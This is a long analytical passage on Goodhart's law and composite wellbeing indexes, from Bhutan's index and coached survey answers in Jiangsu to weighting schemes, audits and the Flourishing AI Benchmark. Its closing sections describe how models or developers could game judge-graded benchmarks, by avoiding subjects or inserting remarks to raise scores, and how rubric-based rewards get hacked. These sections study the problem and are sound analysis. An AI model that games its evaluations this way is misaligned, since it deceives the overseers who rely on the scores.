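Bhutan's fourth king began speaking of "Gross National Happiness" in the 1970s, and the 2008 constitution requires the state to promote the conditions for pursuing it. For the Gross National Happiness Index, interviewers ask a national sample about 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains: psychological wellbeing, health, education, time use, culture, governance, community, ecology and living standards.

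The index adapts the Alkire-Foster method to count what people have enough of. Each indicator has a sufficiency cutoff, such as six years of schooling or eight hours of sleep, and anything above the cutoff earns nothing extra. Someone who has enough on at least 66 percent of the weighted indicators counts as happy. A person can therefore fall short in three whole domains and still count. The formula is

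GNH = 1 − (share of people not yet happy × their average shortfall)

In 2022 about 48 percent of Bhutanese counted as happy. The other 52 percent fell short on about 42 percent of the weighted indicators, which gives an index of 0.78.

Despite its name, the index gives little weight to happiness in the everyday sense. Life satisfaction makes up a third of one domain, or 3.7 percent of a person's score, and the rating of the government's performance makes up about 1 percent. A respondent who praised the government out of loyalty or fear would barely change the result. But respondents report nearly all the data to an interviewer themselves, including their income and hours of sleep.

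As with the MPI, an improvement counts most for people just short of the cutoff. If someone at 63 percent starts sleeping eight hours, their entire 37-point shortfall disappears from the index, whereas the same change removes only 5.6 points for someone at 40 percent.

Officials have had little reason to exploit this. Bhutan published results from surveys in 2010, 2015 and 2022, too seldom to judge anyone's yearly performance. Happiness has influenced policy more directly through a screening tool. Officials use it to score a proposed policy from 1 (negative) to 4 (positive) on factors related to the nine domains. Those scores are the officials' predictions, so a ministry that wanted its policy approved would gain more by scoring it optimistically than by interfering with a national survey.

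An index's results also depend on who is surveyed. In the early 1990s about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people left Bhutan, many of them under pressure from the government, and spent years in refugee camps in Nepal. They left long before the index existed, so their departure was not a way of gaming it, but a survey of Bhutan's residents can't record how the government's policy affected them.

### The British dashboard

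In 2010 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the Office for National Statistics to start measuring national wellbeing. Since 2011 its surveys have asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt the day before. The office publishes the averages in a dashboard alongside measures of health, personal finances, the environment and other areas. The dashboard now has about 60 measures and no overall score.

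No hospital or council loses money for poor results on its part of the dashboard. The government came closest to setting a target in 2022, when it promised to improve wellbeing in every area of the country by 2030 and narrow the gap between areas. It attached no bonuses or penalties to the promise.

Life satisfaction can also affect spending when officials compare projects. Under 2021 Treasury guidance, they may value a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year at about £13,000. A project expected to raise 1,000 people's satisfaction by 0.1 points for a year would then have a benefit of £1.3 million. An official who assumed a rise of 0.2 would double the benefit without changing the national figures. The forecast is the easiest number to inflate, as it is with Bhutan's screening tool.

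### The prediction that targets will corrupt the answers

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey and his colleagues Alois Stutzer and Jana Gallus argue that happiness surveys are trustworthy only while little depends on them. In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, Frey and Gallus (2013) accept that the surveys currently work quite well. People who say they are happy smile more, have fewer problems at work and live longer. Random influences on the answers, such as the weather, cancel out in a large sample.

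Once the government declares average reported happiness to be its goal, each answer also becomes a comment on the government. Left-wing respondents under a right-wing government will tend to understate their happiness, and the government's supporters will exaggerate theirs. Nobody can check the answers, so only a guilty conscience deters lying. *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy* (Frey and Stutzer, 2011) points out that residents also have a reason to understate their happiness if unhappy regions receive more aid.

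An individual respondent has little reason to lie to change the average. In a survey of 100,000 people, one person who answers 5 instead of 7 lowers it by 0.00002. A respondent who lies must therefore do it mainly to express approval or anger. The effect could still be large if many people lie. If a tenth of respondents lower their answers by two points, the average falls by 0.2. Average life satisfaction in the UK rose by only about 0.3 between 2012 and 2019. Frey and Gallus don't predict which way the index will move, because that depends on how many people lie in each direction and by how much.

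They are more worried about the government, which has opportunities at every stage:

- Before the survey, it can influence the public mood through the media.
- When designing the survey, it can change the order of the questions or leave out groups likely to be unhappy, such as prisoners.
- During the interviews, it can pursue people who didn't respond in prosperous areas and ignore those in areas of high unemployment.
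- Afterwards, it can discard very low answers as insincere, or simply alter them.
- If the result is still disappointing, it can adopt a different measure of happiness.

In the end, they argue, the index could rise while people become more miserable.

This is a prediction, and the evidence for it comes mostly from other statistics. In the 1980s Britain tied its headline unemployment figure to the number of people claiming benefits, so stricter rules on benefits reduced official unemployment. Frey and Stutzer quote a 1994 finding that all but one of the many changes lowered the figure. Frey's other examples include hidden government debt in Greece and Italy, and Argentina, where official inflation was 9.7 percent when the true rate was about 24 percent.

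These cases show that elected governments manipulate politically important figures, but not that happiness figures are especially easy to manipulate. The best evidence for that comes from research on how people answer survey questions. The economist Angus Deaton studied a Gallup survey of Americans and found that asking about politics first lowered people's ratings of their own lives almost as much as losing a job would have. A government whose survey opened with political questions could raise its index considerably by moving them to the end.

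Frey and Gallus also argue that voters have little first-hand knowledge of the economy and rely on official figures reported in the media. This is less true of happiness, since voters know how their own lives are going. George Ward's *Happiness and Voting* (2020) found that in European elections, average life satisfaction explained more of the variation in governing parties' vote shares than the usual economic figures. Those voters were probably responding to their own lives rather than to a published index. If so, a government that falsified the index might gain little.

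### Would more indexes help?

Frey and Gallus recommend using many indicators, including income, unemployment and the HDI. They say a government would find it hard to manipulate them all, and that observers could notice when one departed from the rest. But their own examples of manipulated statistics include unemployment, inflation, debt and national income, which are most of the figures they would use as a check. Several of these indicators are therefore vulnerable, although the examples come from different countries and don't prove that one government could falsify everything at once.

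Frey and Stutzer also suggest that having more indicators to choose from could make gaming worse. Happiness indexes are cheap to produce, so a government that can't improve one can invent another, and it can also choose the weights inside a composite. Publishing many indexes helps voters only if someone outside the government produces some of them.

In *Happiness and Public Policies*, a chapter published in Bhutan, Frey proposes that trade unions, environmental groups and others publish rival indexes. He has less faith in an independent statistics office, because even formally independent central banks tend to give way to governments. He expects manipulation to be worst under authoritarian rule. *Political economy of happiness* (2022) treats competition between political parties as a prerequisite for using happiness research well.

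Argentina offers some support for having rival measures. Private economists collected their own prices and published much higher inflation estimates than the government's, and in 2011 the government fined several of them. Happiness is harder to check in one respect, because nobody can verify an individual's answer. But an outside pollster can repeat the survey with a new sample, and a much lower average would cast doubt on the government's figure. Repeating the survey won't help if people are afraid to answer either pollster honestly.

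### Coached residents in Jiangsu

The clearest reports of gaming come from Jiangsu, a wealthy coastal province in China. Around 2009 the provincial government was phoning random residents to find out whether their counties had become "well-off". The calls fit a wider effort that *Bypass the Lying Mouths* (Gao, 2016) describes, in which the Communist Party tries to get information without relying on local officials, who often distort it.

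Local officials responded by telling residents what to answer. China Digital Times' *How Local Officials in Jiangsu Manipulate “Well-off Society” Survey Results* reproduces and translates an answer sheet from Gaochun, a county under the city of Nanjing. Residents were to say that their living standards had improved over the past year, that their income per person was around 8,000 yuan or more, and that they were satisfied with their housing, roads, safety, air, water and noise levels. The sheet gave acceptable answers to ten of the 12 numbered questions. It allowed either answer on whether the household owned a computer, and left the last question, about residents' concerns, open. In a note, residents were told to be truthful about everything else, such as their age and occupation.

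The blogger Guo Yukuan retold a newspaper report from Shiqiao, a town in another part of Nanjing. Village officials had handed out a booklet with 16 model answers, one of which told people to rate their happiness "between 90 and 100" out of 100. Anyone interviewed who gave the right answers would receive 2,000 yuan. On the day of the survey, many home telephones stopped working, mostly those of people who were poor or had quarrelled with the officials. Service returned that afternoon, just after the survey ended.

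If the report is accurate, Shiqiao's officials controlled both the answers and the sample, two of the methods Frey and Gallus describe. But the officials were deceiving the provincial government. Its interviewers may have been honest, so an independent statistics office would not have prevented this.

In Qidong, a city near Shanghai, 94.8 percent of people told provincial statisticians that they were completely happy. This was the highest figure in Jiangsu, and the city's Party secretary boasted about it. Shine's *Peasants bribed to be 'happy'*, an opinion column from about the same period, cites a China National Radio report that the city had forced villagers to lie. Many villagers said they had to claim an income of 8,500 yuan a year when they earned far less.

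The Gaochun account is backed by a document, while the Shiqiao and Qidong accounts are second-hand. China Digital Times also translates a blogger's unverified story that one county closed its schools for the day so that pupils could answer the telephone before their parents did. None of the reports includes an uncoached survey of the same places for comparison, so they don't show how much the coaching raised the results.

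A broad questionnaire gives little protection when officials can reach the respondents. The Gaochun survey asked about income, medical care, public safety, green space and much else, but an official who was already handing out an answer sheet could cover each extra question by adding a line to it.

Even without coaching, fear can affect answers to sensitive questions. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports that more than 90 percent of respondents expressed support for the Party when asked directly, but concludes from two experiments that people were hiding their opposition. The study was about politics and did not measure how honestly people report their happiness. But when a survey on living conditions is also used to grade local officials, even a complaint about the roads is political, and respondents may hold it back for the same reason.

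Some places have continued to turn residents' answers into points. ChinaFile's *Social Conditions Public Opinion Survey* translates a 2018 notice from a district of Chongqing. A question about cleanliness carries 12 points, with a factor of 1 for "clean", 0.4 for "not clean" and 0 for "don't know". If officials multiply the two, an answer of "not clean" still earns the town 4.8 points, while "don't know" earns none. The notice contains no evidence of coaching, but this kind of scoring gives officials a reason to discourage "don't know" answers.

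There is little evidence on gaming elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for happiness in 2016, and government offices in Dubai have asked customers to rate services by pressing a smiling, neutral or frowning face. Staff could easily invite only satisfied customers to press a button, but there is no well-documented case of this, or of officials gaming Bhutan's index. Low stakes may explain the lack of cases in Bhutan, though few outsiders have looked for gaming in either country.

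### An honest government with the wrong weights

The economists Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball argue that even if a life-satisfaction question is currently a good guide to wellbeing and nobody lies, a government that maximizes the score will spend too little on anything the question gives too little weight. The argument comes from a passage they cut from a 2020 paper. Kimball later posted the passage on his blog, Supply Side Liberal, as *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart’s Law*.

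Suppose people care equally about income and time with friends, but their life-satisfaction answers weight income at 0.3 and time with friends at 0.7. A government closes a jobs scheme that was adding 10 units of income and spends the money on community centres that add 8 units of time with friends. Measured life satisfaction changes by −3 + 5.6 = +2.6. The change by people's own priorities, which weight each at 0.5, is −5 + 4 = −1. The index rises while people become worse off, even though all respondents answered truthfully.

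An independent pollster would not catch this mistake, because a second life-satisfaction survey would confirm the increase. To find it, researchers have to ask people what they would choose. In an earlier study of hypothetical choices, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones found that people were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to think it would make them happier or more satisfied. This suggests that the survey questions give too little weight to what money buys. The direction of the error is uncertain for other things, but Benjamin and colleagues suggest that life-satisfaction measures may also give too little weight to the future and the welfare of people in other countries. If so, a government that tried to raise life satisfaction could neglect education and foreign aid.

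Their alternative is to measure many aspects of wellbeing and weight them by people's stated preferences. In a 2014 study, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot listed 136 aspects and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options, such as slightly better health or slightly more freedom. They estimated the weight of each aspect from these choices. Happiness and life satisfaction got high weights, as did family, health, security, values and freedom. In the invented example, the method would give income and friends equal weights, and the index would correctly record the loss of the jobs scheme.

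This answers much of Ravallion's complaint about hidden exchange rates, because the rates come from the people whose lives the index describes. But the weights hold only for small changes from people's present circumstances, so researchers would have to estimate them again as circumstances change. Some aspects overlap, so the index may count the same thing twice. People also differ in how they use a 0-to-10 scale and in what they want, and somebody has to decide how to combine their answers.

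The method doesn't prevent strategic answers either, and it gives respondents a second thing to misreport. Someone who wants more money for hospitals could understate their own health and exaggerate how much they value health when choosing between options. A local official could use an answer sheet to coach people on both.

### The case for life satisfaction

Benjamin and colleagues wrote their paper in response to *A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2020), which argues that wellbeing should be the goal of government. Frijters and colleagues trace the idea to ancient Greece and the Enlightenment. In choosing a measure, they stress citizens' political agency, which for them means relying on people's own evaluations of their lives.

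A single life-satisfaction question has the advantage of letting each respondent decide what matters. A person who cares little for money can leave it out, and no committee has to decide how much sleep should count relative to schooling. Bhutan's index, by contrast, applies the same cutoffs and weights to every adult. Frey and Stutzer object that a government which collects people's ratings and then maximizes them reduces citizens to filling in a form. They think people should also be able to debate and vote on the goal itself, since some put faith or freedom ahead of happiness. The two positions are closer if the government uses the survey results to inform elections and debates instead of trying to maximize them.

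The practical case for measuring life satisfaction is stronger than the case for making it the only target. Governments already pay close attention to national income. Benjamin and colleagues think national income overvalues consumption, while life satisfaction seems to undervalue it. Because the two probably err in opposite directions, a policy that raises both is less likely to have done so only because of bad weights. But neither measure directly counts future generations or people abroad, so both could rise while a government neglects them.

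## When more indicators help and when they do not

The seven cases had from one to about sixty indicators, and the number alone predicts little about how much gaming followed.

| Case | Indicators | Rule of combination | Stakes | Who produced the data | Independent measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet factories | One dominant, several after 1965 | Weighted sum | Bonuses, careers | Factories | Almost none | Managers followed the weights; innovation suffered; fraud continued |
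| Schools | Two to eight subjects, often with attendance or graduation | Averages; in the US also all-must-pass | Sanctions, cash, reputation | Test agencies and schools | NAEP in the US | Inflated scores, some real gains |
| English hospitals | 9 key targets, 36 others | Key targets first | Managers' jobs, autonomy | Hospitals | Patient surveys, Scotland | Waits fell; some false figures; harm outside the targets |
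| Chinese officials | Many | Points and vetoes | Promotion | Local officials, later automatic monitors | Satellites, health registrations | Cleaner air and water; much false reporting |
| Doing Business | 41 | Simple average | Prestige, investment | Local experts, Bank staff | Surveys of firms | Reforms on paper and some real ones; staff altered data |
| HDI and MPI | 3 dimensions; 10 to 12 indicators | Geometric mean; weighted count with a cutoff | Mostly low | Government agencies, household surveys | Household surveys | No proven gaming of the indexes; false figures where money followed the data |
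| Happiness indexes | 33 in Bhutan, about 60 in the UK | Weighted count with a cutoff; dashboard | Low, except in Jiangsu | Residents, through interviewers | Very little | Coaching in Jiangsu, no documented gaming in Bhutan |

English ministers relied on nine key targets, and independent evidence largely confirms that waiting times fell. The World Bank had 41 indicators, but its staff still altered the data. The HDI and Bhutan's index have the least recorded gaming, but little depended on either, so we can't attribute that to their breadth.

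The source of the data seems to matter more than the number of indicators. In most of the serious frauds, the people who reported a figure also gained from it. When authorities changed only the source, the reported figures changed immediately. Reported particle pollution in Chinese cities rose by 35 percent, and New York's teachers apparently stopped inflating scores near the pass mark. When authorities changed the indicators instead, as Soviet planners did in 1965 and English ministers did with Progress 8, people mostly found another way to game them.

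The seven cases are weak evidence for a general rule because they are only the ones investigators happened to document, and the table omits any gaming that nobody discovered. Theory helps explain why the cases came out as they did.

### What averaging can do

The statistical argument for many indicators is that their errors tend to cancel when averaged. Suppose each of n indicators equals the goal plus an error, and the errors are unrelated, each with a typical size (standard deviation) of e. Because the errors are unrelated, their variances add, so the sum of the errors has a variance of ne². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves e²/n. The typical error of the mean is therefore e/√n, so the mean of four indicators has half the typical error of one.

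El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, seem to use the wrong factor in this formula. They multiply the square root of the summed squared errors by 1/√n. If every error equals e, the result is also e, so averaging would not reduce the error. The factor should be 1/n, and their argument still holds with this correction.

Errors are seldom unrelated, however. If each pair has a correlation of r, the typical error of the mean is

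e × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

When r is 0.3, averaging five indicators reduces the error to 0.66e, compared with 0.45e when r is 0. Averaging twenty reduces it to 0.58e, compared with 0.22e. Adding more indicators can never bring the error below √0.3 × e, or about 0.55e, so the first five achieve most of the possible reduction.

Gaming is one cause of correlated errors across indicators, because one trick, such as test preparation in Kentucky or an answer sheet in Jiangsu, can raise many scores at once. If someone adds ten points to every indicator, the mean rises by ten points no matter how many indicators there are.

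The size of rare, extreme errors also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang imagine an authority that picks the candidates with the highest measured scores, and ask whether those candidates are really the best. If errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), stricter selection keeps yielding better candidates, though the measure gradually becomes less informative among those at the top. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality.

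In one of their examples, true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the measure's errors are heavy-tailed. As the authority becomes more selective, the average quality of its choices first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the same as if it had picked at random. For errors of this kind, they suggest a rough safety limit. If the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, the authority should pick no fewer than the top 14 percent. To pick the top 1 percent safely, it would need a measure with a correlation of about 0.99995.

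Averaging doesn't remove this danger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that the mean is as heavy-tailed as its worst component. Suppose a hospital deserves about 60 points from each of five inspectors. Four give it 58, 60, 61 and 62, but the fifth has taken a bribe and gives it 100. The mean is 68.2, while the median, the middle score, is 61. The median works well against one corrupt inspector, but it is a poor choice for an index whose five scores measure different things, because a government could let the two lowest collapse without changing the result.

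These calculations assume that the errors are unrelated to the goal, which is doubtful where the worst performers have the most reason to cheat. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. With normally distributed errors, the goal still improves as selection gets stricter, provided that the goal varies more than the error. They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, and strict selection pushes the goal towards its minimum. They leave the combination of several measures to future work, so neither paper proves that a broad index is safe.

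### When people choose what to improve

Selection models describe an authority choosing among candidates whose scores contain accidental errors. A factory director or head teacher deliberately looks for flaws in the measure and exploits them, so a composite's resistance to gaming depends on the easiest way to raise its score.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic model of this problem. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but sees only imperfect measures of the results. The worker's pay is a fixed wage plus a weighted sum of those measures. Time spent on one task leaves less time for the others, so a higher reward for one task usually draws effort away from the rest (effort substitution).

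Take an invented clinic whose manager has 100 spare staff hours and earns a bonus on an index of three scores:

| Indicator | Weight | Hours to raise it by one point | Gain in the index from 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing infections | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Short waits | 0.3 | 5 | 6 |
| Completed forms | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |

The manager puts all 100 hours into forms, even though they have the smallest weight. Raising the index by one point takes only 10 hours of work on forms (2 divided by 0.2), compared with about 17 on waits and 20 on infections. Without forms in the index, and with the other two weights scaled up in proportion, the manager would have spent the hours on shortening waits, so adding the third indicator left patients worse off.

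In practice each further point usually gets harder to gain, so the manager would eventually turn to another score. The designers could also make the three equally attractive by setting the weights in proportion to the hours, at about 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12. But the weights would then reflect how hard each score is to raise rather than how much it matters. The manager also knows those hours much better than the designers do.

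A geometric mean changes how the manager divides the time, without anyone having to know the hours. Suppose the scores start at 40 for infections, 60 for waits and 90 for forms. With the same weights, the manager would spend about 86 of the 100 hours on infections and the other 14 on forms, because infections have the lowest score.

That works only if preventing infections is the quickest way to raise the infection score. If staff can raise it by a point in one hour by testing fewer patients, an hour spent avoiding tests adds 0.5 to the weighted sum, five times as much as an hour spent on forms. The geometric mean makes the incentive to avoid tests even stronger. Schools in England could similarly raise their scores with little teaching time by entering pupils for the ECDL certificate.

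Holmstrom and Milgrom use their model to explain why an employer may sensibly pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. Weak incentives for everything can be better than strong incentives for the part that is easy to measure. This fits the Soviet 1930s, when bonuses were small and the use of gross output as an indicator did less harm than it did later.

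Weak incentives have a cost, though, as Scotland's longer hospital waits suggest.

As a compromise, Manheim suggests rewarding people for reaching an adequate level but not for exceeding it. This removes the reason to push a score to extremes, but it creates a pass mark, with the usual threshold effects. A limit can also become a target. He cites a safety rule that capped airline crews' working hours, after which airlines tried to schedule their crews as close to the cap as possible.

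### What the index leaves out

An index also omits things people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to such things when a machine pursues an objective that leaves them out, and compares the problem to incomplete contracts between people.

In the model, the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past a certain point more of one means less of another. A machine indefinitely pursues a fixed objective that counts only some of the attributes.

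Under the first theorem, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level if this process converges. If one were higher, the machine could reduce it slightly and improve its score by using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the score includes.

The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends online content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. The value to people is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares from exceeding 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2, diversity and wellbeing start at 6, and none can fall below zero. The total is 16. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, the system raises them first by using spare resources and then by taking resources from the other two. The total can reach 20, when all four are at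 5. If the system keeps going, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

How bad the end point gets depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. The second theorem concerns worlds where, for any level of wellbeing, however low, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. This happens, for example, when extra amounts of each attribute bring less and less benefit for the resources they use. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes wellbeing below any given level, whether the objective counts three of 40 attributes or 39.

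The English eye department fits the model closely, because new and follow-up appointments used the same clinic time. The American school districts that took time from other subjects for reading and mathematics also fit it, and so do the Riazan farms that slaughtered their herds for that year's meat. At Mid Staffordshire, nursing care and the financial target competed for the same money.

The theorem assumes that the objective records its chosen attributes accurately, so it does not cover falsification, such as the World Bank's altered data, Chinese cities' invented blue-sky days or the vaccinations that never took place. A government could include everything people value in its index and still receive false figures.

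People and institutions also rarely pursue one objective to the extreme. Parents complain, laws protect some unmeasured work, and many professionals care about things that earn them no bonus. English hospitals cut waits while treating more patients, apparently because they had some slack or could become more efficient. The early gains in the model are also real. NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) with a mostly favourable review summary, which raised a concern about whether the results apply to real settings.

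Simulations suggest that even strong optimization of an imperfect measure often does no harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained programs on imperfect objectives in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, more training on the imperfect objective first raised and then lowered performance on the true one. This is evidence that such failure is not inevitable, but the percentage does not estimate how often a government index would fail, because the imperfect objectives were random mixtures of the true objective and another one.

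Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping before the decline begins. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that in practice nobody can observe the true goal, so nobody knows exactly when to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two other remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change anything the objective leaves out, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. Under this rule, the eye department would have had to keep its follow-up appointments at their old level while seeing more new patients. But the rule works only if somebody knows what was left out, and the list may be very long.

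The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly so that it always counts whatever would currently benefit people most for the resources used. This leads to steady improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and the revisions come quickly enough. Soviet planners added indicators after each distortion appeared, but they learned of the problems late, and the ministries kept demanding output.

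### Wider coverage and minimum standards

Adding indicators is the right response to effort substitution when the neglected work can be measured honestly. The clinic's patients would benefit from a fourth indicator, covering follow-up care, if staff could raise its score only by providing that care. But each new indicator costs money to collect and reduces the weight of the existing ones.

A rule that requires a passing score on every indicator penalizes neglect more heavily. If the clinic had to reach 45 on infections to receive any bonus, its manager would spend the first 50 hours raising that score from 40, and only then work on the forms. If the passing score were 60, the manager would need 200 hours, twice the time available, and could only give up or falsify the figure.

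The threat of the bottom rating helped pupils in Texas, but the veto over protests led Chinese officials to detain petitioners. A minimum standard therefore seems safest where people can reach it and can't easily hide a failure.

### Secret and random weights

If people exploit the weights, a government could hide them or choose them at random. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces this idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who in 1830 wanted to keep civil service candidates from knowing which parts of the syllabus an examination would cover. It also cites Bevan and Hood, who recommended more randomness in hospital assessments for the same reason.

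Ederer and colleagues extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model by adding a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier for them, while the employer doesn't. When the weights on the tasks are public, the worker concentrates on the easier one. Ederer and colleagues show that no public set of weights can get both kinds of worker, those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier, to put effort into both tasks. This holds even if workers can choose among several sets of weights. The employer instead promises to toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task counts for more.

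Suppose the weights will be 0.8 and 0.2, but the worker doesn't know which task will get the larger one. The worker has 100 hours, and an hour produces 1.1 points on the first task or 1 point on the second. Putting every hour into the first task earns a weighted score of 88 or 22, an average of 55. Splitting the hours equally earns 54 or 51, an average of 52.5. Most people would give up 2.5 points on average to avoid the risk of scoring 22.

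If the first task produced 2 points an hour, however, a worker who concentrated on it would earn 160 or 40, an average of 100, while one who split the time equally would earn 90 or 60, an average of 75. Some workers would then prefer the gamble. Ederer and colleagues likewise find that random weights can beat every public scheme when the difference between the tasks is small. Public weights do better if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't much need both tasks done. Even where random weights do better, the employer has to pay the worker for bearing the extra risk.

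None of the seven governments or institutions drew its weights at random, so there is no direct test of random weights. Soviet factories before 1965 come closest to a test of unstated weights, and their directors still worked out that gross output decided almost everything. Manheim warns that participants can infer a secret measure from the rewards that follow, and that evaluators who are themselves judged by the results may leak it.

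Published weights are easy to exploit. *U.S. News* ranked American law schools with a public formula that gave 25 percent of the weight to the quality of incoming students and 20 percent to graduates' success in finding jobs. Ederer and colleagues report that some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise that group's median test scores, and created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

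Hidden weights give the evaluator discretion, though, and the evaluator may be the one who cheats. If the World Bank's managers could have chosen the weights after seeing the results, they could have raised China's rank without altering the data. As a safeguard, Manheim proposes committing to the procedure in advance and having someone with no stake in the result carry it out. A public lottery for the weights would meet both conditions, but he expects people to see it as unfair, and a hospital that lost money because of the draw could understandably complain.

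Secrecy and randomness offer little protection against someone who can falsify every indicator. The answer sheet from Gaochun would have worked under any weights because it covered nearly all the questions.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that choosing one of several measures at random might discourage gaming about as well as averaging them all, at a much lower cost. An inspectorate that could not afford five expensive measures, such as interviews with former patients, could then afford one. They offer this as a question for research and do not prove how well it would work.

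### Independent data and unrewarded audits

Independent data collection deals with falsification directly, and the seven cases offer more evidence for it than for any other remedy. Its main limitation is that even when the figures are accurate, people can confine their improvements to what the collector sees, as some Chinese officials did near air and water monitors.

The people who collect the data also need to be independent of everyone who wants a particular result, and the World Bank's staff were not. Equipment, travel and trained staff cost money, so a poor country may have to choose between measuring a service and improving it.

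Auditing a random sample can be much cheaper than collecting all the data again. A check of 20 hospital records will find at least one false record about 99 times in 100 if a fifth of the hospital's records are false, but only about a third of the time if one in fifty is. A check of existing records also can't find follow-up appointments that nobody made or patients who are no longer on the list.

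For those, an auditor needs a separate measure of the goal with no reward attached, such as NAEP or the surveys of English patients. Without a reward, people have little reason to improve what these measures cover. NAEP's samples were also too small to identify which schools had inflated their scores.

Governments will be tempted to add a good independent measure to the index, or to stop paying for it because it has no official use. They can also explain away its results, as managers at Mid Staffordshire did with the published death rates.

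## AI evaluators that score flourishing on several dimensions

Composite wellbeing scores now exist for AI systems as well as for countries. They measure whether a chatbot's answers would help people live well, and another AI model usually scores the answers. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) built one such composite, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, for the technology company Gloo, and describe it in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*.

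### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

The benchmark has seven dimensions: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first six come from a measure of flourishing that Tyler VanderWeele developed at Harvard. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture. VanderWeele had treated religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a part of it.

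More than two thirds of the 1,229 questions have a known correct answer, and most of these come from existing exam sets in subjects such as medicine and philosophy. The other questions ask for advice, and judge models grade the replies using a checklist of 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply is actionable. Each yes adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. A reply can earn at most 32.5 points, and it loses 100 if it is judged to promote harmful behaviour. Negative totals become zero, so such a reply always scores zero. The other totals are rescaled to a maximum of 100.

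Each dimension gets three scores: the share of exam questions the model answers correctly, its average grade on advice questions about that dimension, and its average grade on replies to other advice questions that the judge considers relevant to the dimension. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of these three, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, came last with 44. None reached the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. Every model did worst on faith, where the average was 35, compared with 81 on finances.

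The geometric mean made little difference to o3's score, since a simple average of its seven dimensions would be 73, but it has more effect on what a developer would improve next. Raising o3's faith score by ten points, from 43 to 53, would add about 2.2 points to the total, while ten more points on finances would add about 1.1. A developer who wanted a higher score would therefore start with faith, either by giving religious users better answers or by adding religious remarks to everyone's answers.

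The health scores of the best and worst models raise doubts about the judges:

| Model | Exam questions | Health advice | Other advice, graded on health | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78 | 92 | 80 | 83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23 | 88 | 76 | 54 |

The small model did no better on the exam questions than someone guessing among four options. Yet the judges graded its health advice only four points below o3's. Sensible general advice may require less knowledge than a medical exam, but the judges may also have rewarded answers that merely sounded helpful. Hilliard and colleagues had not yet compared the judges' grades with those of human experts, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Still, the exam questions and the geometric mean kept the small model's health score well below o3's.

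The third score also has a loophole, because a model can protect its average by avoiding a subject, much as the employment office in Campbell's example avoided difficult cases. A reply about retirement savings that never mentions the user's family probably won't be scored on relationships, whereas one that mentions them clumsily may lower the score. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that their relevance rule does not distinguish complete answers from incomplete ones.

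The benchmark tests finished models. Using its score to train a model would put far more optimization pressure on the benchmark, meaning a much harder search for ways to raise the score. Hilliard and colleagues would like developers to include wellbeing in training as well as testing. None of the training experiments described below used their benchmark, but most of them also took their rewards from judge models that applied weighted lists of criteria.

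### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. Developers train models with rubrics when the answers, unlike sums or computer programs, can't be checked automatically. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a judge scores each one. The training software then adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This process, a form of reinforcement learning, repeats for hundreds of steps.

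Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. The judge decides separately whether each criterion holds. Criteria with positive weights describe things the answer should contain, and criteria with negative weights describe things it should avoid. The reward is

R = (weights of wanted features present + weights of unwanted features avoided) / (sum of all weights)

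where every weight counts as a positive number. Here is an invented rubric for a parent whose baby has a fever, with two possible answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when the baby needs emergency care | 4 | Yes | No |
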